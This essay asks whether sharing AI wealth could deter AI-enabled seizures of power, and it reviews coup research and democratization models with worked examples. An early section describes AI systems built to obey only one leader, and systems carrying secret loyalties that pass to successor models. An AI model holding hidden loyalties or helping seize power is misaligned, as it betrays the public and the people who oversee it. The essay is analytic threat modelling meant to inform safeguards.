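# Would sharing AI wealth prevent a seizure of power? Redistribution, elite promises and theories of democratization

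## What is an AI power grab, and why might shared wealth prevent one?

A power grab is an illegitimate seizure or extension of political control by a person or small group, inside or outside government. It counts as an AI-enabled coup when AI systems do much of the work that once required human supporters. Some researchers now rank this among the gravest dangers of advanced AI, close behind the better-known worry that AI systems might escape human control. One suggested safeguard is to share the wealth that AI produces. If that wealth reached nearly everyone, and people trusted that it would keep coming, fewer leaders might try to seize power and fewer people might help them.

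This idea has roots in political economy, which has long explained the rise and fall of democracies by struggles over income between an elite, the small group that holds most wealth or political power, and everyone else. In one influential account, elites gave poorer people the vote because nobody would have believed a mere promise of money. These theories describe societies whose rulers needed workers and soldiers, and it is unclear how well they apply to a society run largely by machines.

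### Who seizes power, and how

In a military coup, senior officers typically order troops to occupy important buildings, then announce a new government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) reports more than 200 successful coups by soldiers or other elites between 1950 and 2010. Very few took place in mature democracies.

Plotters might need only a tenth of the armed forces to carry out a coup. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, an Oxford organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, explains why in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). He draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues in *Seizing Power* that soldiers mostly want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side. If most of them believe the coup has already succeeded, they go along with it, even when a majority privately prefers the old government.

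Keeping power is harder than seizing it. Davidson mentions a case in Ghana in which a military government gave way to a more democratic one because discontent had spread so widely that the country, where the soldiers also lived, no longer functioned well.

A self-coup, which Davidson calls an executive coup, is a power grab in which someone already in office removes the limits on that office. It usually grows out of democratic erosion, in which an elected government gradually weakens elections, courts and other checks, so it rarely has a clear date. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for about 40 years when Hugo Chávez won office with a mandate for socialist reform. Over the next two decades, the government removed nearly every check on its own power. Mature democracies have resisted military coups well, but Davidson thinks they look much less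 secure against their own elected leaders.

Seizure of power by a company's leaders has the fewest historical precedents. American fruit companies once helped to arrange coups in poor countries, but Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has turned its weapons on its own government. He suggests this is because the weapons need soldiers, who are trained by the military and feel bound by the law, and because several competing manufacturers would have to conspire. Advanced AI could remove both obstacles, since autonomous weapons need no soldiers and one, two or three companies might end up with all the strongest AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Davidson also describes a scenario in which a group builds its own armed force instead of subverting an existing one.

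Growing very rich is not in itself a power grab in this sense, but wealth can help someone carry one out. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* treats power grabs as one of three routes by which a few people could end up making all the important decisions. The other two are wealth so great that its owners can bypass institutions, and damage to the public's ability to understand events and act together. Each route makes the others easier.

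### What AI would change

Even a dictator depends on people to fight, administer and produce. Davidson and colleagues identify three dynamics that could reduce this dependence once AI outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyber offence.

The most direct route to an AI power grab is singular loyalty. A head of state or a general could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only that leader. Human officials can object, stall or tell a journalist, and human soldiers can refuse to fire, but AI systems built only to obey would do none of these things.

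AI systems might also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve the law or the public while actually serving whoever shaped them. Because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, a secret loyalty could spread from one generation to the next.

The third dynamic is exclusive access. A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to out-plan, out-argue and eventually overpower everyone else. This is already made more likely by the small number of organisations that can afford to develop frontier AI, and it would become more likely still if a government merged the leading projects for national security.

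These dynamics favour different people. A president might need only the first and could pursue it openly, by arguing that military machines should obey their commander-in-chief as earlier weapons did. Company leaders start with better access to AI, but they would have to hide any loyalty they built in, and a new testing method might expose it years later. Davidson notes that a modern military would also run hundreds of different AI systems on different equipment, monitored by security staff who already worry about foreign spies. He considers it an open question whether one company could control all of those systems.

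The evidence for this account is indirect. It comes from the history of ordinary coups, a few laboratory demonstrations of models with hidden behaviour, and an argument about what much stronger systems would make possible. AI also doesn't have to obey orders to help seize power. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, quotes Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which instructs Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The constitution compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. However, training may not produce such refusals reliably.

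Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against AI assistance with coups, audits of AI systems for secret loyalties, several independent suppliers for military systems, and wide access to AI itself. They want to spread capability, information and authority, but their recommendations don't include spreading income.

### The hopeful argument

Benefit-sharing does appear on a closely related list. In *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)*, a summary of his work, the philosopher William MacAskill, also of Forethought, names four ways to reduce the risk of AI-enabled coups: constraints on what AI will help with, a wider range of military suppliers, export controls to slow autocracies, and efforts to "promote credible benefit-sharing". The essay behind the summary, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), applies the last idea mainly between countries,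 arguing that if the United States could bind itself to share the gains from advanced AI, other countries would feel less need to race for it.

Applied within a country, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Sharing lowers what a seizure would gain. A leader who is sure of a generous portion of a vast new income adds less by taking the rest.
2. Sharing makes accomplices harder to recruit. People who are already comfortable and secure want more for taking part in a crime that could cost them everything.
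3. Sharing gives many people something to defend. A population that expects to lose by a seizure has reason to protest, strike and disobey.
4. People believe that the sharing will last while the political order lasts, and that a seizure would put it at risk.

If all four hold, sharing should mean fewer attempts to seize power, and more failures among those that happen.

In support of the first premise, MacAskill observes that a certain 80 percent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 percent chance of the whole pie and a 20 percent chance of nothing. The two are equal on average, so the certain share is better only because extra wealth matters less to someone who already has a lot.

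Suppose each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a leader's satisfaction, and a failed plotter keeps 1 unit of wealth. If total wealth is 10 units and an attempt to seize all of it has an 80 percent chance of success, the attempt is worth as much to the leader as a guaranteed 6.3 units (10 to the power 0.8), so only a share above 63 percent would deter the leader. If AI raises total wealth to 1,000 units, the same calculation gives about 251 units, so a guaranteed share of just over 25 percent would be enough. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the general point in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025): when the gains from managing AI well are enormous, decision-makers who understood this might care more about increasing total wealth and less about increasing their own share.

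The argument could fail if a power grab becomes more likely to succeed. In the same calculation, if the chance of success rises from 80 to 99 percent, the leader of the 1,000-unit economy will accept no less than about 933 units. Advanced AI would plausibly both enlarge the economy and improve a plotter's odds, and the argument holds only if the first effect outweighs the second.

The argument also assumes that plotters want wealth. Davidson and colleagues list other motives, including ideology, personal glory and a sincere belief that disaster will follow if someone else is in charge. A bigger dividend does little to satisfy any of these. Sharing wealth also requires funding, and heavy taxes might give a rich minority a reason to overthrow the government.

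The second premise fits ordinary experience of bribery better than it fits Singh's account of coups. If soldiers side with whoever looks likely to win, their pay matters less than what they expect other soldiers to do. Comfort might still matter earlier, when a plotter has to recruit the first few colonels. Davidson thinks the main obstacle to recruiting soldiers in the United States is instead their loyalty to the Constitution and their expectation that their comrades share it.

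The Ghanaian case mildly supports the third premise, since it suggests that a discontented society can wear down a government that has all the guns. But Ghana's rulers needed the cooperation that people were withholding, and Davidson and colleagues warn that AI workers could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective.

### Why a promise to share may fail

The fourth premise, which contains the word "credible", is probably the hardest to satisfy. House insurance shows why. A homeowner and an insurer both gain from a contract that gives the owner protection and the insurer a premium. After a fire, the insurer would do better to keep its money, but the owner buys the policy anyway because a court will force the insurer to pay. Without a court, the owner would expect to be cheated and wouldn't buy insurance, so both sides would lose a deal they wanted. This is a commitment problem: a promise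 that would benefit both sides fails because the promiser will later gain by breaking it and nothing will stop them.

A promise to share AI wealth could fail even if it is sincere. A company or government might make the promise while it still needs public support, investors or votes. Once it has the strongest AI, it might no longer need these, so it would have less reason to keep the promise. It might also control the courts that could otherwise enforce it.

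*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026) argues that certain bargains are possible only while their outcome is uncertain, just as a house can be insured only before it burns down. At present, no executive, official or citizen can be sure who will control the most powerful AI, so each has a selfish reason to agree that whoever does must share the wealth. Davidson and colleagues argue similarly that even powerful people should want rules against coups as long as a rival might be the one to seize power.

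An early agreement still has to be enforced. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI systems might eventually do this by verifiably carrying out a treaty, whatever the parties later want. That would make the commitment problem much easier to solve, provided that no party could reprogram the systems.

The form of sharing also affects how easily those in power can reverse it. Redistribution uses taxes and transfers to change incomes after people have earned them, as when a government taxes an AI company and sends every citizen a monthly payment. Those in power have to keep that promise again every year, and they can break it just by passing a smaller budget. Predistribution spreads ownership, skills or tools so that incomes are less unequal before taxes, as when every citizen holds shares in the company from the start. The asset is handed over once, and to undo this those in power must take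 something that people already hold. Predistribution may also leave fewer fortunes large enough to finance a power grab. But shares are secure only if courts enforce ownership, and a ruler who has captured the courts could cancel shares as easily as payments.

So the hopeful argument depends partly on whether sharing wealth has ever kept a would-be ruler from seizing power, or an elite from taking it back. If it has, we also need to know whether it worked only because rulers needed the people they were paying.

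## Why would an elite give people the vote instead of paying them?

During the nineteenth century, most Western countries extended the right to vote to people who owned little or nothing. The wealthy men who passed these laws had good reason to expect that poorer voters would tax them. If these men had only wanted to calm the poor, payments would have looked cheaper, because they could later stop making them.

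In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that payments often failed because elites could not commit to continuing them. People who could threaten a revolution today knew that they might not be able to tomorrow, and they expected the payments to end when the threat did. Acemoglu and Robinson explain the vote as an answer to this commitment problem. It let people set taxes themselves, and an elite would find that power much harder to take back than a payment.

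### How the model works

*Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) gives a simpler version of the model. Society is divided into an elite and citizens. The elite is a small share δ of the population and earns a much larger share θ of all income. It starts out in power and pays no taxes.

Each period then runs as follows:

1. Both groups learn whether a revolt is possible. The probability is q, whatever happened in earlier periods. A lost war, a bad harvest or a recession might create such an opening. At other times a revolt would destroy the whole economy, so nobody attempts one.
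2. The elite represses the citizens, gives them the vote, or keeps power and offers them a transfer.
3. Unless the elite has repressed them, the citizens decide whether to revolt. A revolt always succeeds, but it permanently destroys a share μ of income. The citizens divide the rest and the elite gets nothing.
4. If the citizens have the vote and do not revolt, they choose the tax rate, now and in every later period. (The authors deal with coups against democracy separately.)

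Revolt is attractive to the citizens only if the elite's share of income (θ) is larger than the share that the fighting would destroy (μ).

Suppose the elite keeps power and offers a transfer. In quiet periods it has no reason to pay, so citizens can count on the money only now and in later periods when a revolt is possible again. They also care less about the future than the present, and discount each later period by a factor β. They accept the offer only if

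y_p + (1 − β(1 − q))T ≥ (1 − μ)ȳ/(1 − δ)

Here y_p is a citizen's own income, ȳ is average income and T is the net transfer. The right-hand side is what each citizen would have after a revolt, with the surviving income divided among the citizens alone. The left-hand side is the value of the elite's promise, expressed as a steady income per period. This gives the present period a weight of 1 − β and all later periods together a weight of β. A citizen receives T for certain now and with probability q later, so the total weight on T is (1 − β) + βq = 1 − β(1 − q).

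### A worked example

Let average income be 100. The elite is a tenth of the population and earns 60 percent of all income, so each of its members earns 600 and each citizen earns 44.4. A revolt would destroy half of all income, and β is 0.9.

Taxes also waste some income. At a tax rate τ the loss is τ²ȳ/2, so a 20 percent tax wastes 2 and a 40 percent tax wastes 8. Citizens who could choose the rate would set it at about 56 percent, because above that the extra waste would cost them more than they gained. Each would receive a net transfer of 15.4.

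A citizen therefore gets 59.9 under democracy and 55.6 from a revolt, so citizens with the vote have no reason to revolt. The elite also prefers democracy to revolution, because each member would keep about 307 instead of losing everything.

Suppose the elite keeps power and offers the same transfer of 15.4 whenever a revolt is possible. If a revolt is possible in one period out of five (q = 0.2), the transfer has a weight of only 0.28 and adds 4.3 to a citizen's income. The promise is then worth 48.8, so the citizens would rather revolt. If a revolt is possible in four periods out of five (q = 0.8), the weight rises to 0.82 and the promise is worth 57.1, which is enough to prevent a revolt.

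| What citizens have | Value per period |
|---|---|
| Their own income only | 44.4 |
| Promised transfers, rare threats (q = 0.2) | 48.8 |
| Revolt | 55.6 |
| Promised transfers, frequent threats (q = 0.8) | 57.1 |
| Democracy | 59.9 |

The promise starts to work when q reaches about 0.69.

### Why rare threats bring the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts that the better citizens are at threatening the elite, the later they will get the vote. Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2017) note in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* that most theories of regime change predict they will get it sooner.

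A frequent threat of unrest makes the elite keep its promise to pay. If a labour movement can bring the country to a halt in most years, people can trust the elite to keep paying, because it will need peace again next year. Citizens who can threaten the elite only once in a generation can't rely on this, so they have to use that chance to win something that will outlast it, such as the vote.

In the example, the citizens who pose the more frequent threat end up with less than those who pose a rare one. The elite doesn't have to offer them the full 15.4, because a tax of about 36 percent in threatening periods makes the promise worth 55.6, the same as a revolt. Each member of the elite then keeps the equivalent of 446 per period. The citizens who pose a rare threat get democracy and end up with 59.9, even though they wait five periods on average for their first chance to revolt.

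The example has so far left out repression. In the book, repression always works and costs everyone a share of their income for that period. When threats are rare, the elite seldom pays this cost. With q at 0.2, even if the elite lost its entire income in every threatening period, it would still average 432 per member, well above the 307 it would keep under democracy. So the citizens in this example get the vote only if the elite cannot rely on its soldiers. With q at 0.8, repression beats transfers only if it costs less than about 31 percent of income each time.

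This seriously qualifies the paradox. When threats of revolt are rare, the elite's promises are worthless, but repression is also easier to sustain because it is seldom needed. Anything that makes repression easier or more reliable weakens the elite's reason to give anyone the vote.

Repression also explains why the model produces democracy only at middling levels of inequality. In a very equal society, citizens have too little to gain from a revolt to threaten one. In a very unequal society, they would vote for such high taxes that the elite prefers to repress them. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest Singapore as an example of the first and South Africa before 1994 as an example of the second.

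### Can citizens hold the elite to its promise?

The calculations above assume that both groups respond only to present conditions. But real citizens remember broken promises, so they could demand payments in quiet periods too and threaten to punish the elite at their next opportunity if it stopped paying.

Acemoglu and Robinson consider this possibility in the book and find that it makes promises more credible but doesn't remove the problem. In the worked example, with q at 0.2, the fear of losing power at the next opening would make the elite pay a tax of up to about 32 percent even in quiet periods. That raises the value of its promise from 48.8 to 57.9, so the citizens would accept it. The threshold for q below which the promise fails drops from 0.69 to about 0.09.

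Much then depends on whether millions of people can remember a broken promise for years and act on it together when the chance comes. They would also need to believe that others will do the same. An organised party or union could help them do this, but a crowd that forms during a bread shortage probably could not.

The possibility of democracy also weakens the punishment the elite faces for breaking its promises, which makes breaking them more tempting. If revolution were the only penalty, the elite would risk losing everything. But because it can give citizens the vote when the next threat arrives, it risks only higher taxes.

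### The correction and the reply to it

In *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) correct Proposition 1 of the model they first published eighteen years earlier. The proposition is the formal statement of the paradox. In its original version, the elite gives citizens the vote at the first threat if q is below a single threshold, and pays them if q is above it.

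The worked example shows a gap in that result. Suppose q is 0.2 and the citizens are certain they will get the vote at the next opening. A single payment now, with the vote to follow, is worth 55.9 to them, slightly more than the 55.6 from a revolt, so they would accept the payment and wait. The elite would much rather pay once than give up power, so it would delay. But if it delayed at every opening, its promise would again be worth only 48.8 to the citizens, and they would revolt.

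Neither certain democracy nor permanent delay is stable, so both sides have to choose partly at random. In the example, the elite gives citizens the vote with a probability of about 87 percent at each opening. Otherwise it offers the largest payment it can, and about one time in five the citizens reject the offer and revolt. The elite is certain to give citizens the vote at the first threat only if q is below about 0.18. As q rises from there to 0.69, the probability falls gradually to zero.

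The paradox still holds in a weaker form, since any one threat is less likely to bring the vote when threats are frequent. But here revolution can happen below the threshold, which the original paper ruled out, even though everyone reasons correctly.

The gamble arises because the elite must choose between full democracy and none. In *Democratization as a Continuous Choice*, Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2020) responded to the correction by treating representation as a matter of degree. They had already built such a model in a 2017 paper, in which the elite chooses the probability that the majority will control policy in any given period. For simplicity, they assumed that the majority has no income of its own and that taxation wastes nothing.

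The elite grants the least representation that will prevent a revolt. In the notation above, this is 1 − μ/(β(1 − q)), or zero if that number is negative. If a revolt destroys half of all income and β is 0.9, the majority gets 31 percent of the control when q is 0.2 and 7 percent when q is 0.4. Once q passes 0.44, the majority gets none, because transfers alone will prevent a revolt.

In this version, which does not involve gambling, the elite gives citizens only as much as they would gain from a revolt. Citizens so treated have nothing valuable to expect from the next chance to revolt, so a single payment cannot persuade them to wait. The paradox therefore returns, with representation falling smoothly as threats become more frequent. Dower and colleagues found that pattern in local assemblies in Imperial Russia, but later spending there did not fit the commitment explanation.

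Granting power in small amounts can make the elite look weak, a danger these models leave out. In *Democratization or Repression?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (1999) consider citizens who do not know how well the regime could resist them. They would accept a modest concession if they knew the regime could defeat a revolt, but when they are unsure, the same concession might convince them that it is close to collapse and lead them to revolt. The elite may then have to choose between repression and full democracy.

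Their example is Argentina in 1912. A mainly landowning elite faced uprisings by a middle-class party and opposition from workers and peasants. It moved to full-scale democratization, though it could have tried to satisfy the middle class alone.

### Britain, where the vote came first

Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that fear of disorder drove each extension. The first followed the Luddite riots of 1811–1816, the Peterloo Massacre of 1819 and the Swing Riots of 1830. It raised the electorate to only 813,000, leaving about 23 million people without a vote.

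One well-known piece of evidence for this account is weaker than it looks. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, as wanting reform to prevent the necessity of revolution. Osborne (2017), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, points out that their quotation joins two statements from different occasions. He also argues that by "revolution" Grey meant a wholesale change to the electoral system, including universal suffrage, not an uprising. This reading is plausible, although Grey also mentioned the danger of "violent disturbance" in the same passage. The argument about 1832 does not depend only on the quotation, because the unrest is well documented.

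The next reform supports the theory better. Lord John Russell tried several times in the 1850s to extend the vote to better-off workers, arguing that this would prevent a revival of radicalism, but the House of Commons saw no need for it. Then the economy declined sharply, new reform organisations formed, and riots broke out in Hyde Park in July 1866. Parliament passed the second Reform Act in 1867. The electorate grew from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, and workers became the majority in every urban constituency. The 1884 act doubled the electorate.

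Party competition is another possible explanation. Benjamin Disraeli, who led the 1867 bill through the Commons for the Conservatives, may have hoped that grateful new voters would support his party. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt this because the act enlarged the electorate by 145 percent in the boroughs but only 45 percent in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong. The party lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson think both parties had come to see reform as inevitable and each wanted to write the details. On this view, Parliament passed the act because of unrest, and party rivalry helped shape its terms.

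Redistribution did follow in Britain. The proportion of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900. Between 1906 and 1914, Liberal governments introduced health insurance, unemployment insurance and state pensions. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to about 19 percent in 1927. In the model, new voters raise taxes immediately, whereas much of Britain's increase took decades, over a period that included the First World War.

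Britain may also fit the theory unusually well. In *Democracy by Mistake*, Treisman (2020) finds that theories in which elites deliberately choose democracy may explain up to about a third of democratizations since 1800.

### Germany, where the payments came first

Germany had at least as much social unrest as Britain and France. Its workers were far better organized, and its Social Democratic Party was the largest left-wing party in Europe. Britain and France had no strong socialist parties in this period, and their trade unions were unimportant. If organized pressure alone produced democracy, Germany should have democratized first.

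Germany instead built a welfare state. In the 1880s its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, introduced insurance for workers against sickness, accidents and old age. Acemoglu and Robinson cite the historian Williamson, who describes the main aim as avoiding revolution "through timely social reform" and reconciling workers to the state. In the model, German workers could trust these benefits to last because their movement would still be there if the government tried to withdraw them.

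The contrast with Britain is not entirely clear-cut, because all German men over 25 had the right to vote after 1870, before the insurance laws. But their votes gave them little control, since parliament could not appoint ministers or discuss foreign policy, and landlords controlled voting in the countryside. Germany thus had a wide franchise without the transfer of power that, in the theory, makes the franchise valuable. A ruler can apparently give people both votes and benefits and still keep most of the important decisions.

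The arrangement lasted until the German armies collapsed on the Western Front in 1918. With army units in revolt and the economy failing, a revolution had become much easier, and the old elite could no longer buy peace with benefits alone. It accepted a parliamentary democracy, the Weimar Republic, in 1919. The new state greatly increased redistribution during the 1920s.

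## When do the rich overthrow a democracy that taxes them?

The Weimar Republic lasted until 1933. Argentina's first mass democracy began in 1912 and ended with a coup in 1930, and coups ended two later ones in 1955 and 1976. But Britain never took back the votes it had granted. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) explain the difference with a second commitment problem, in which the poor are the ones who cannot make a credible promise.

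### A promise that voters cannot keep

In a democracy, the poor majority sets taxes, and the elite can respond with a coup. A coup disrupts the economy and costs the elite part of its income, so it is most tempting in a recession, when there is less income to lose. Voters see the danger and cut taxes until it passes. But the elite knows that voters will raise taxes again once the economy recovers. Voters would commit to moderate taxes if they could. Because they can't, the elite may choose a coup even though it makes the whole society poorer.

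The worked example from the previous section shows how much the elite stands to gain. *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (Acemoglu, 2026) derives the tax rate that voters prefer. In the example, that rate is (θ − δ)/(1 − δ), where θ is the elite's share of income and δ is its share of the population, which is still a tenth.

If the elite earns 60 percent of all income, voters choose a tax rate of 55.6 percent. Each member of the elite pays 333 out of 600 and gets back 40, the same transfer everyone receives. Democracy therefore costs each of them about 293 per period. If the elite earns 30 percent, the tax rate falls to 22.2 percent. Each member then pays 67 out of 300 and gets back 20, for a net cost of about 47. Halving the elite's share of income cuts the cost of democracy to each member by 84 percent, because voters apply a lower rate to a smaller income.

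### When a coup pays

Suppose a crisis makes a coup possible in one period out of five, without itself reducing anyone's income, and β is 0.9 as before. Suppose also that the next crisis forces the elite to give back the vote, as happens in the unstable societies of Acemoglu and Robinson's model. If voters never cut taxes, a coup saves each member of the elite the cost of democracy, c, now and in every period until the next crisis. If s is the probability of a crisis, those savings are worth

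c/(1 − β(1 − s))

or about 3.6 times c. If voters suspend taxes in every crisis, a coup saves only about 1.9 times c, because the elite would have paid nothing in those periods anyway. The elite compares these savings with the income that the coup would destroy.

| | Elite earns 60% | Elite earns 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Income of each elite member | 600 | 300 |
| Cost of democracy to each member | 293 | 47 |
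| If voters never cut taxes, a coup pays when it destroys | any share of one period's income | less than 56% |
| If voters suspend taxes in crises, a coup pays when it destroys | less than 94% | less than 30% |

A coup that destroys half of one period's income would therefore leave the rich better off in the unequal society, whatever voters did. In the more equal society, voters could prevent the coup by suspending taxes in crises. Acemoglu and Robinson call a democracy semi-consolidated when it survives but the threat of a coup limits how much voters can tax the rich. In a fully consolidated democracy, voters can set taxes without considering that threat.

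Voters' promises become more credible when crises are frequent, just as the elite's did in the previous section. In the unequal society, if crises came in two periods out of five, suspending taxes would deter any coup that destroyed more than 19 percent of a period's income. When no concession can prevent a coup, voters tax as much as they can while democracy lasts. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may explain the short-lived, highly redistributive populist governments of Latin America.

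A binding limit on taxes could prevent a coup in the unequal democracy. If a constitution capped the tax rate at about 30 percent and voters still suspended taxes in crises, the elite would no longer gain from a coup that destroys half a period's income. Each citizen would still gain 12.2 in quiet periods, compared with 15.4 without the cap, because much of what the higher rate takes from the elite is wasted. The United States had a limit of this kind until 1913, when the Sixteenth Amendment removed constitutional restrictions on income tax. As the amendment shows, the weakness of such a limit is that voters can change a constitution.

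The figures for the more equal society depend heavily on the assumption that a coup is temporary. Citizens there have less to gain from a revolt, and if it would destroy half of all income, as in the earlier example, they would never attempt one. The elite could then keep power permanently. Even if voters suspended taxes in every crisis, a permanent coup would save each member of the elite about 338, more than a period's income. Equality makes each year of untaxed rule less valuable, but it may also make that rule last longer. A technology that could suppress every later revolt would let the elite keep power permanently in unequal societies too.

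### Taxing wealth or spreading ownership

In this model, taxing the elite to pay citizens gives the elite a reason to stage a coup, because a coup would abolish those taxes. A monthly payment might still give its recipients a reason to defend democracy.

Wider ownership gives the rich less to gain from a coup, because ordinary people who already earn more before tax vote for lower taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that land and education reforms helped to consolidate democracy in Costa Rica after 1948. They also see some support for this view in Venezuela, which redistributed 19.3 percent of its agricultural land after democracy returned in 1958. Land reform may have made a coup by the rich less likely, but it did not protect Venezuelan democracy from Hugo Chávez, an elected president.

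The danger of a coup comes before a reform is complete. In the example, cutting the elite's share of income from 60 to 30 percent takes 300 from each member before any tax. After tax, each would have 253, compared with 307 if voters had only taxed them heavily. So an elite that expects such a reform has even more reason to stage a coup than one that expects only taxes. Land reform also takes time, which gives its opponents a chance to stop it with a coup. Acemoglu and Robinson point to the coups in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973, which all came during attempts at land reform.

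New rulers can also take assets back. Venezuela's military government repealed a land reform law as soon as it seized power in 1948. In Chile, 43 percent of the land that Salvador Allende's government had expropriated went back to its previous owners or otherwise left the reform. That reversal was large but partial, whereas in the model a coup ends all transfers at once. Acemoglu and Robinson note that their argument only needs asset reforms to be harder to reverse than taxes, not permanent.

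For AI, this suggests spreading ownership early. Giving citizens shares in a company while it is small takes little from its founders. Doing the same once the company is enormously valuable would look to its owners much like land reform.

### Do the rich really launch coups to avoid taxes?

The evidence from recent coups doesn't fit this theory well. Slater, Smith and Nair's *Economic Origins of Democratic Breakdown* covers 139 countries between 1972 and 2007 and finds that military coups were less common where taxation was more redistributive. This correlation alone doesn't refute the model. Voters who fear a coup may keep taxes low, and a weak state may be both bad at collecting taxes and easy to overthrow.

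If the rich launched coups to escape taxes, redistribution should fall afterwards, but Slater and colleagues found no systematic fall. In Southeast Asia, where they thought this explanation should work especially well, successful redistribution did not prompt authoritarian takeovers, and the authoritarian rulers who did take power did not reverse it. They conclude that democracies break down because states are weak, not because classes are fighting over income. The tax motive may still have mattered in particular cases, such as Chile, but it looks like a poor general explanation of coups since the 1970s.

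One possible reason is that the rich rarely carry out coups themselves, although the simple model assumes they do. They need an army, and its officers have interests of their own. *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (2010) treats the army as an agent of the elite. An elite with autonomous weapons that obeyed it would not need such an agent, so the simple model might describe a future coup better than past ones.

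### Wealth that can leave

The political scientist Carles Boix argues that it also matters whether the rich can move their wealth out of a government's reach. This depends on asset specificity, or how much value an asset loses if its owner moves it elsewhere. An investor can transfer money abroad in seconds, which a landowner can't do with a field.

Boix's working paper *Democracy and Inequality* (2001), which preceded his book *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003), argues that voters limit taxes on mobile wealth even without the threat of a coup, because high taxes would drive it away and reduce revenue. If wealth cannot leave, voters can tax it almost to the point of expropriation, so its owners have much more reason to oppose democracy.

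In the worked example, suppose the elite earns 30 percent of all income, but its wealth is so immobile that taxes waste only half as much as before. Voters would double the tax rate to 44.4 percent, and the cost of democracy to each member of the elite would double from 47 to 94. Acemoglu and Robinson similarly expect democracy to be less secure in countries that depend on natural resources, because taxing those resources does little economic damage.

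Boix divides society into rich, middle and poor. The rich can repress everyone else, ally with the middle class against the poor, or let everyone vote. They compare the taxes they would pay under each arrangement with the cost of repression. Democracy is most likely when incomes are fairly equal, wealth is mobile and repression is expensive. It can also arise where wealth is immobile if incomes are equal enough, which may be why farming societies such as the Swiss cantons and the north-eastern United States became democratic early.

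Boix tested the theory in *Empirical Evidence*, a chapter of the 2003 book, using data from 1850 to 1990. *The Economic Origins of Democracy Reconsidered* (Freeman and Quinn, 2012) separately tests the role of capital mobility by comparing autocracies that were open to world finance after the Second World War with those that were closed. Among closed autocracies, those with moderate inequality were the most likely to become democratic. Among open ones, the chance of becoming democratic rose with inequality. This fits the idea that elites resist democracy less when they can hold their wealth abroad, although the study covers how autocracies end, not how democracies do.

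### What Boix expected from AI

In 2021 Boix applied his theory to AI in a handbook chapter. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, describes two possible futures. Under quasi-automation, AI replaces all workers except the highly skilled. Under full automation, production and distribution need no workers at all. (Boix discusses policing separately.) His predictions are as follows:

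| | Quasi-automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of capital | Gain | Gain strongly |
| Concentration of capital | May increase | May increase |
| Highly educated workers | Gain | Lose |
| Other workers | Lose | Lose |
| Average income | Higher in advanced economies; unchanged or lower in less developed ones | Same as under quasi-automation |
| Income inequality | High | Extremely high, if capital is expensive |
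| Asset specificity | Declines | Declines steeply |

In rich countries, some of these changes favour democracy and others threaten it. Boix expects rich democracies to survive, partly because they have so far and partly because wealthy people may mind taxes less as they grow richer. He adds that extreme poverty, which may once have been the main cause of revolutions and coups, has nearly disappeared.

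Boix also relies on elections to correct the damage. If automation hurts enough voters, politicians who want to keep their jobs will offer training, welfare programmes or limits on the technology. He thinks this requires that the shock not be too sudden or too large, and that politicians still answer to voters. He already had doubts about the second condition. The richest 0.01 percent of American households gave 10 to 15 percent of all contributions to federal campaigns until the early 1990s, but 40 percent in 2012. AI companies that employ few people might also stop supporting public education and health, which earlier employers backed because they needed capable workers.

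Advances in AI have since made some of his assumptions outdated. Boix thought quasi-automation was the most likely outcome and relied on a 2017 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who judged that jobs involving new ideas were at low risk. AI systems now write software and prove new mathematical theorems, while many manual jobs still need people. A university degree therefore offers less protection than Boix expected, which weakens his first remedy of educating people for non-routine work. If educated workers lose out too, the rich lose the allies that quasi-automation would have given them. More voters would want redistribution, which would increase both the pressure on the elite and its reason to resist.

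The speed of change has also made his first condition harder to meet. Elections come every few years, while AI systems can improve substantially within months. A government could spend a whole term training workers for jobs that AI learns to do before the training ends.

Boix was less certain about who would own AI. He thought it might lead to a few giant firms or make machines so cheap that almost anyone could set up an automated workshop. So far, many people can use AI cheaply, but only a few organisations can afford to build the most capable systems.

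He also expected AI to make repression cheaper, mainly by helping governments identify and monitor opponents, and thought governments might one day have a fully robotic police force. In his theory, cheaper repression would weaken democracy even if nothing else changed. In the worked example, each rich person would pay up to 293 per period to keep the poor from voting in the unequal society, and up to 47 in the more equal one. If machines brought the cost of repression below 47, democracy would be at risk even in the more equal society.

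### Can AI wealth leave?

Boix expects AI to make wealth more mobile because companies can use digital know-how almost anywhere and governments struggle to control it across borders. Some of an AI company's assets are mobile in this way. A trained model is a set of files that someone can copy to another country, and engineers can emigrate.

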